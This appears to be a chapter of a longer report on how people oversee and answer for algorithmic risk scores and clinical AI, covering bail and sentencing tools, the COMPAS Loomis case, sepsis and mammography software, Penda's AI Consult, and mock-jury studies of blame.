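Fear of blame probably pushes officers towards accepting high scores. If an officer lowers a woman's risk level and her former partner kills her, the record identifies the officer. A judge who rejects a recommendation for cash bail runs a similar risk, yet the Dane County judge did so in 162 of 335 cases. Fear of blame therefore doesn't guarantee deference, and it may influence judges less because they can't be sued over the decision and it is their job to make it.

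The difference in role seems the most plausible of these, but no study has separated them. Police could run a trial like Dane County's in which all officers record their own risk level before a randomly chosen half see the computed one. Withholding a warning about a woman in danger would be hard to justify, so the other half should see it after a short delay. Researchers could then compare each officer's first and final answers to measure how much the score changed them, and check whether busy officers changed theirs more.

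### Who answers for an override

Judges override the instrument often enough that it is hard to claim its score alone determines the outcome. A judge who rejects a quarter of its recommendations can't plausibly say that she had no choice about the rest, and a defendant's lawyer is right to address the argument to her. The researchers who wrote the formula and the county that set the cut-offs still have to answer for the recommendation. In a close case like the one in the PBS report, their work may determine whether a man goes home.

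The same freedom to depart from a recommendation can bring back the bias that a formula was meant to limit. In Virginia, Black offenders got longer sentences than the instrument advised. A single appeal would rarely expose that pattern, because each sentence might look reasonable on the facts of its case. Someone has to compare hundreds of decisions to see it. A court that uses a risk score already has most of the information this requires: the recommendation, the decision and the defendant's record. If the court also required a short written reason for each departure, harsh or lenient, it could ask a judge why she so often jails people with out-of-state addresses, for example, and she would have to defend the practice as well as the individual order.

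## Observation of systems in use in hospitals and clinics

Observing systems in routine use can reveal alert fatigue, which an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't produce. A nurse who receives dozens of false warnings a week will probably start dismissing warnings unread, including the occasional true one. Observation also shows how staff work around software that slows them down, whether a model that did well in one hospital fails in another, and whether patients are any better off. Researchers rarely measure the last of these. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only four used patients' outcomes.

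Hospitals often judge a new system by comparing the year before it arrived with the year after. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 of them die. It then installs an alert, which prompts doctors to diagnose and treat sepsis in another 50 people with mild infections who would have recovered anyway. With 150 sepsis patients and the same 20 deaths, the hospital's sepsis death rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent, although the alert has saved nobody. Hospitals may also buy such systems after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better even without them. Counting deaths among all patients avoids the first problem, and comparing similar patients over the same months, with and without the system, avoids the second.

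### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and prompt treatment makes survival more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed about two thirds of sepsis cases there. Elsewhere its AUC ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor had already spotted the infection.

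Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old one at every site. Epic reported that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

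Most of the new version's alarms are still false. To compare the four sites, Wong and colleagues set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases. Their figures imply that at Michigan it would flag about 190 visits per 1,000, and only 25 of those patients would develop sepsis. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or give its staff far too many alerts. The 60 per cent excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count came back, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's cases, so the alert would have caught only about 42 per cent of the total.

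Alerts can also distort the figures that researchers use to judge them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A false alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore be counted as a correct prediction, and a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated isn't counted as missed. Sepsis rates stayed level when the new version arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

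### Mammograms with one reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software selected which mammograms needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two readers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and that their reading workload was 44 per cent lower.

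Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12 per cent reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with the software to 18 per cent more. This was just inside the 20 per cent limit that the researchers had set, so the trial did show that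 the software was unlikely to increase interval cancers much.

According to ecancer, radiologists with the software found 76 more cancers at screening (338 against 262) in groups of nearly equal size, but only 11 fewer women had interval cancers (82 against 93). Without the software, the remaining 65 might have been found at a later screening, or never. The trial covered a single screening round, as AJMC notes, so it can't yet distinguish these possibilities. The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 74 to 81 per cent, but it would have reached 78 per cent even if interval cancers hadn't fallen at all, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it.

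A software update could also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the MASAI software gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the version used in the trial.

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read each mammogram. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to use software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The software tagged 57 per cent of mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists to mammograms it rated highly suspicious, but only after they had judged them clear.

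Radiologists saw the software's warning for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal. If the software had cleared those mammograms with no human reader, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers but spared nearly 1,900 other women a recall.

Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of women differed. The raw detection rate was about 8 per cent higher with the software. After adjusting for differences in the readers and in the software's ratings, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the gain at 17.6 per cent, or one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Their checks support the adjustment, but more than half the reported gain depends on it. Most of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never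 become dangerous.

Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag. The shorter readings could be a sensible use of time or a sign of complacency. The researchers couldn't time readings done without the software, so they can't show whether the tag itself made radiologists hurry.

### Colonoscopies without the software

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark them on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients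 they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

This before-and-after comparison does not establish that the doctors had lost skill, because it included no centres that went without the software throughout. The later patients may have been at lower risk, or the doctors busier. A change in patients would have to be large to explain the whole drop. For example, if doctors find adenomas in 40 per cent of high-risk patients and 20 per cent of the rest, the share of high-risk patients would have to fall from 42 to 12 per cent. Smaller changes in patients and workload could still account for part of the drop.

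Even if the software caused the drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a marker and searched less carefully when there wasn't one. In that case, their attention might return within weeks of switching the software off, whereas they would need retraining to recover a lost skill. Following the same doctors for several months without the software would help show which had happened.

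### A warning after the clinician has decided

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult system uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes. Officers had to request each check in the first version, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It displays a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the officer can choose to open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

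AI Consult responds to what the officer has already written, so it is less likely to anchor her than an answer offered first. When it agrees with her, it takes almost none of her time. It will irritate her if the threshold for red alerts is too low. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the officer had finished writing. A green tick can also give her false reassurance. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent doctors who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits where the final treatment signal was green, and in 68 per cent where it was red.

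Their study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, covered 39,849 visits. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it for the others without showing them the alerts. At first, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, so seeing the alerts had made little difference. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software was slow and that some clinicians were writing up prescriptions after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late to act on a warning. Penda sped up the software, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The unresolved share then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest.

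After these changes, officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than officers without it. But the reviewers identified errors from the officers' notes, and AI Consult led officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

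Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, but the software assigned the ratings, so officers may partly have learned how to avoid a red one.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda with patients' health as the main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included emergency care, missed diagnoses and return visits for unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult. Both differences could be due to chance.

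The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the first, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, and some officers in the control group may already have learned from the alerts.

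The effect may also have been weak because officers often didn't do what the alerts advised. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts thought only 284 of these decisions were justified. The experts hadn't met the patients, and officers may have had reasons they didn't write down, but this looks much more like under-reliance than automation bias. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the system.

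### Who could overrule the software, and who could see it fail

| System | Its role in practice | Who could override it | Who could notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | An alarm that directs staff to certain patients | Any clinician who received an alert | Analysts who compare scores with later diagnoses |
| MASAI software | A gatekeeper for the second reader, and a marker of suspicious areas | The radiologist, on whether to recall a woman | The screening programme, up to two years later |
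| PRAIM software | A sorter of mammograms, and a check after the first reading | Either radiologist, who could also leave it off | The other radiologist, and later the programme |
| Colonoscopy software | A tool that marks possible growths on live video | The doctor | Someone who tracks detection with and without it |
| AI Consult | A reviewer of the officer's notes and plan | The officer, after acknowledging a red alert | Penda's quality team, which could see alerts and final notes |

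Clinicians could overrule the software in every system, but only when it showed them its output. A doctor can dismiss a sepsis alert, but if the model rates her patient as low risk, no alert appears and she may not know about the rating. In MASAI, the radiologist could still recall a woman with a low score, but no second reader would catch a cancer the radiologist missed. Radiologists' practical control came closest to their formal control in PRAIM, where two of them read every mammogram and sent back about half the safety net's warnings.

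Penda's officers also had real control, and in the trial they often used it to leave out good advice. In the earlier study, they had that freedom but were under pressure from managers, who counted unresolved red alerts. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. She could keep the prescription, but the unresolved alert would count against her.

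In the first weeks of Penda's rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts weren't yet reliably visible, and Penda couldn't establish whether the officer had seen them. The officer had the formal power to act on the alerts, but the people running the software controlled whether the alerts reached her.

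## Surveys and mock-jury studies of blame

If an American family sues over a missed bleed, jurors who have never read a scan may decide whether the radiologist was at fault. There are still too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study, as Tacconelli and colleagues note, so researchers have members of the public each read a short, invented account of a harm and judge the doctor's conduct. The researchers randomly vary a detail, such as whether the software flagged a problem, to see how much it changes the verdicts.

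These studies measure perceived responsibility, which may differ from what is fair and from what a court would decide after hearing expert witnesses. Perceptions matter even in cases that never reach a jury because, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, most malpractice claims settle and the likely verdict influences the settlement. Surveys and interviews of professionals measure what people say they do, which may also differ from what they do.

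### A flag the radiologist rejected

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested two cases in which a radiologist missed something and the patient's side sued. In one it was a brain bleed, in the other lung cancer. Some participants read that AI software had also missed it, and others that the software had found it. Some also learned how often the software was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

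| What participants read | Brain bleed (652 people) | Lung cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct flag from the software weakened the radiologist's defence in both cases. Software that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not clearly help her, since the drop from 56.3 to 50 per cent could be due to chance. Telling participants the software's error rates helped her considerably in the brain-bleed case. The effect was smaller in the lung-cancer case, where each group had only about 136 people and the differences could also be due to chance.

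Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is. If so, telling jurors the error rate corrects that misconception. The rate is also relevant evidence, because jurors need to know how often flags are false to judge whether a competent radiologist might have dismissed one. A 50 per cent rate is realistic for the two weaker systems in the Stockholm comparison, but the best system's flags were wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the experiment doesn't show how jurors would respond to that figure.

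The 1 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Baird's team suggest that it reminded participants that AI is imperfect, which made them more forgiving of a human's mistake. But participants may instead have thought that a bleed missed by such good software must have been very hard to see. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because only 4.5 per cent of the Stockholm scans showed a bleed. A program that cleared every scan would have been wrong about just 4.5 per cent of them.

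The effect on a whole jury could be larger than the effect on individuals. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like those in the brain-bleed study. The chance that at least seven of them initially favour the patient is 56 per cent if the case involves no AI, and 92 per cent if the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag. If the initial majority usually persuades the rest, a 17-point shift among individuals becomes a 36-point shift among juries. The study's participants heard no expert witness, however, and in a real trial a good one might move all 12 jurors in either direction.

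### Reading the scan before and after the software

In March 2026 the same group published a further experiment in *Nature Health*, with Michael Bruno of Penn State among the researchers. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it as a study of how AI fits into a clinician's work. In the experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI software had flagged. In one version she read the scan once, with the software's result available. In the other she read it alone, then again after seeing the result.

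Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found that the radiologist had breached her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when she read it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points, so the observed 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 53 per cent figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier brain-bleed case, although the two studies had different participants.

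The result is surprising, because the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice, the second time after a correct warning. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The first point is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the case, since the radiologist had rejected the software's answer. Jurors more likely thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care.

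In an AI-second workflow, the radiologist reads a scan before and after seeing the software's result. The researchers expect this to reduce anchoring and automation bias as well as legal risk, but the experiment tested only the legal risk, not whether two readings find more bleeds. Two readings may also take longer than one. A hospital that uses triage flags would have to hide each flag from the radiologist until she had recorded her first reading, while still letting the flag move the scan up the worklist.

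According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the software misses the abnormality. A second reading could even increase liability if the radiologist mentions a possible bleed in her first reading and drops it after the software finds nothing, because the record will show that her first reading was correct.

The hospital usually chooses the workflow, but these jurors judged the radiologist. A department that gives her time for only one reading therefore shifts more of the liability onto her.

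### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues ran what they believe was the first experiment on this kind of liability. In their scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer was treated at a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system advised either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

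Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so physicians' opinions matter more there than those of the public. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received (a higher rating means less risk of liability):

| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
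|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Both teams focus on the difference between accepting and rejecting the same advice. But a physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual one, and people may disapprove of either choice. Comparing cases with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI system's support for it. In 2020, that support raised the average American rating by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard or unusual. By 2023, the increase was only 0.42 points.

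Tacconelli and colleagues present their American result as a replication. The pattern recurred, but the effect of the AI system's support was about a third as large. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people. The later study also excluded almost half of its American participants because they hadn't finished the survey or had failed attention checks.

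Neither experiment included a physician without an AI system, so neither shows whether having one makes a doctor more or less vulnerable to a lawsuit. Each study also used a single cancer case. The 248 German physicians all came from four university hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom German courts appoint.

### How liability could produce deference

Suppose a radiologist sees a flagged line along the falx and thinks it has a one in ten chance of being blood. If she dismissed the flags on 100 such scans, she would miss ten bleeds. If all ten patients were harmed and sued, and one juror who voted like those in the Brown study decided each case, she would lose about seven cases. Without the software, she would lose between five and six. If she reported every line as blood, she would avoid these lawsuits, but 90 patients would face unnecessary scans or hospital stays.

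Liability already gave radiologists a reason to report doubtful lines, and the AI flag strengthens that reason by about 30 per cent, even when the radiologist has good grounds to think the flag is false. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that his group had also found that wrong AI output can cause radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A radiologist who accepts flags for legal protection would be more likely to make such mistakes, and patients who had needless tests as a result would rarely have a case that reached a jury.

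The pressure applies mainly to positive findings. None of the participants judged a radiologist who reported a bleed that wasn't there, so the studies can't show how jurors would weigh an unnecessary operation against a missed bleed. They also don't show that doctors respond to the pressure. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists rejected more than half of the software's late warnings about mammograms, which suggests that any legal pressure they felt was not overwhelming. Tacconelli and colleagues accept that doctors don't calculate their legal risk for each patient, but expect the risk to affect them through hospital policies and insurers.

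A hospital could weaken radiologists' incentive to defer to the software by recording how often the software's flags are false, which would give radiologists an error rate to cite to jurors. In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist whose jurors knew that half the flags were false did slightly better than one who had no software, though that difference could be chance.

### Does blaming the machine spare the human?

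Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked Americans about bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, using real defendants' records and scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. In their first experiment, 200 people each read about eight defendants. In each case a judge had taken advice, from an AI program in four cases and from another human judge in the other four. Participants rated the adviser's responsibility in eight senses of the word.

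Participants held the AI and human advisers similarly responsible for causing the outcome and blamed them to a similar degree, even though they thought the human adviser had more authority, more of the necessary skill and a greater duty to protect the defendant's rights or prevent further offences. Blame was among the lowest-rated kinds of responsibility for both advisers, so the similar ratings don't mean that participants blamed the AI heavily.

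Participants gave their highest ratings to the statement that the adviser should justify its advice, and they expected this of the program almost as much as of the human judge. If a program can't answer for its advice, the people who built it or brought it into the court would have to meet that expectation.

Advisers also received more blame when the defendant got bail than when he didn't. If judges and officials expect to be blamed the same way, they have a reason to favour detention. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and 59 per cent called themselves liberal, so the wider public might assign blame differently.

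The judge in the story always followed the advice, but Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, so their experiment can't show whether people blamed the judge less because a program had advised her. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the judge too, and compare how much people blame her after advice from a program, advice from a colleague and no advice.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people, over three studies, about decision-making AI systems and their developers and users. Participants put a lot of blame on both developers and users. They blamed developers mostly according to whether the decision seemed unfair, and users according to how harmful it seemed. Neither factor had much effect on blame for the AI system, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Participants who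 thought it made sense blamed the system about as much as the people involved, and the rest didn't blame it.

These findings suggest that people don't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up, since they can blame a developer heavily and still blame the user. The Brown study is consistent with this, because participants didn't clearly blame the radiologist less when software had missed the same bleed. But she was the only party they could find at fault. Some might have cleared her if they could also have found against the manufacturer or the hospital.

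Explanations could shift blame. Lima and colleagues found that a simple explanation from the AI system did not change how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. When the explanation revealed discrimination by race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which users got less blame if a machine explained its mistake. A hospital or court might therefore be able to use an explanation to protect its staff, and Lima and colleagues warn that people in power could exploit explanations this way.

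### What clinicians say about final responsibility

In interviews about AI, clinicians mostly expect to answer for the result themselves. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 staff at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patient outcomes but relied on AI output, and they wondered who would be liable if a system malfunctioned. Many found it hard to trust systems that gave no clear reasons, especially in rare or complex cases. Of the 28 clinicians, 17 were laboratory scientists or technicians and only six were doctors, so their views may not represent those of doctors on the wards.

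Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten cancer specialists from six European countries for *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*. Most described AI as a partner that could save time and supply information, but most also said that responsibility for care stays with the doctors and their team. Some thought that developers, and whoever recommends or imposes a system, might share responsibility. Another concern was that future doctors would feel less responsible for decisions they made with AI.

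The interviews took place in 2023 and early 2024, and the doctors were mostly imagining a future system. Their responses show what they believed a doctor should answer for, but they might judge differently after a system they were required to use had contributed to a patient's death.

Neither study estimates how many clinicians use AI. Everett and colleagues' trial included far fewer physicians who were new to generative AI than the similar trial a year earlier, but doctors who volunteer for such trials are probably more interested in AI than other doctors.

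### How many judges use AI?

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the main US federal courts below the Supreme Court, and 112 replied in December 2025. Nearly 62 per cent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22 per cent did so daily or weekly. The survey listed only chatbots and legal research software, so the figures don't cover risk scores such as the PSA.

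Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed AI tool, three of them weekly, later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". If the later answer is correct for all 15, the share of judges who had used AI falls to 48 per cent. Some of the 15 may not think of an AI feature in familiar research software as AI, or may have ignored uses they considered trivial.

Although the sample was random, most of the judges in it didn't reply, so the results could be biased. The share of the sample that had used AI could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the nonrespondents had, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to answer. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about that group.

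Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30 per cent of judges. Only five of the 110 who answered the question said AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions. Two reported using it to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions. Judges may be reluctant to admit to such uses, even in a confidential survey.

*Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu's article in the Washington Post, describes these uses in more detail. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case. Two state judges also said they decide first. For the decision, this is an AI-second workflow. Rodriguez also uses AI before hearings to build a timeline, suggest questions for the lawyers and identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.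 This can influence what he looks for, much as a triage flag does for a radiologist. He describes the software as "an extra set of eyes" and says he still does his own preparation.

Judges also answer for work their staff prepare. Jaitley and colleagues found that a third of judges allow their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Most either hadn't been offered training by the court administration or weren't sure whether they had. One judge's law clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI system cited didn't exist. Other judges said they didn't know whether their staff used AI, which would make it hard for them to explain how it had influenced a draft they signed.

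## Court cases and incidents

A court reviewing a judge's decision has to infer from what she said and wrote whether software informed it, while researchers can ask her in a survey.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. He was rated high risk on all three scales, which cover pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. According to the report, the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in sentencing.

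The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He also treated the shooting as an aggravating factor and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that his COMPAS score had denied him due process. He said that he couldn't check its accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, that the score was based on other people's behaviour, and that it took account of his sex. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. The printout listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and the court said he could have disputed those or argued that other facts showed the score to be wrong. It also said that a score based on groups could help a judge reach an individual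 sentence if it was one factor among several. The court held that including sex made the scores more accurate, although the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it.

But the court set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must justify the sentence with reasons independent of the score. Any report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the scores on Wisconsin offenders, and that some studies suggest COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

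These limits are hard to apply together. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community, but the score must not determine whether that person goes to prison. If the judge decides that the person can't live safely in the community, prison is the probable result.

### Can a judge know how much a score counted?

Loomis lost largely because the justices accepted that the score had received "little or no weight". Their main evidence was the sentencing judge's own account. At a hearing after Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it.

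He may have been right, since the Dane County judge's decisions usually matched the PSA's recommendation even when she hadn't seen it. But he couldn't be sure, because he had read the score before sentencing and nobody could repeat the sentencing without it. Even a randomised trial like Dane County's can measure only a score's average effect, not its effect on one defendant.

The score also probably could not corroborate much, because such scores depend largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's guide, which the court cites. The judge gave Loomis's history as one reason to refuse probation and the score as another, so he may have counted the same arrests twice.

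Requiring other reasons for the sentence doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that the crime and Loomis's record could justify three to eight years' confinement, and that the judge chose six but would have chosen four without the score. The other reasons would still support six years, so an appeals court applying the rule would find nothing wrong, even though the score had added two years.

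Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. A judge can follow that instruction only if she can tell whether she is considering the score or relying on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the instrument's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That discussion wouldn't show how much weight the judge gave the score, but it would give a defendant something to dispute.

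Abrahamson also admitted that the justices didn't understand COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. Communications of the ACM argues that judges can't accurately weigh a recommendation if they don't know how the system produced it. The written warnings help only a little, because a judge who reads that nobody has validated the scores in Wisconsin knows to trust a score of 9 less, but not whether to treat it as an 8 or a 5.

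If a judge recorded a provisional sentence before seeing the risk score, an appeals court would have better evidence of the score's influence because it could see whether the sentence had changed. The judge might still stick to her first answer out of pride, or record it carelessly.

The *Loomis* ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin court drew on a similar 2010 Indiana decision, which lets Indiana's judges use scores to decide how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length. The Wisconsin court did not decide whether treating men and women differently in the formula violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis hadn't made that argument.

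### Joshua Sampson's heart screening

Loomis challenged the court's use of the software. In Alabama, a widow sued both the doctors who used a medical software program and the company that supplied it.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect his father had died of. The clinic offered a programme of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise. Its employees entered them into a program that marked each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols.

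The program classified the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound, and the report put the results in the normal range. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and a private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle. Dr Jeffrey Saylor, one of the clinic's two owners, said in his deposition that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film while Sampson was alive.

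HeartWise told the trial court that it sold a screening program, not a diagnostic one, and that the clinic's doctors used their own judgment to decide on treatment. This defence relies on the instrument view of decision support. A licence that leaves medical decisions to the clinic lets the developer argue that it owed the patient no duty of care, and that the doctor's decision caused the harm rather than the software's report. The patient hasn't signed the licence and may never see it, but it can affect whom his family can successfully sue.

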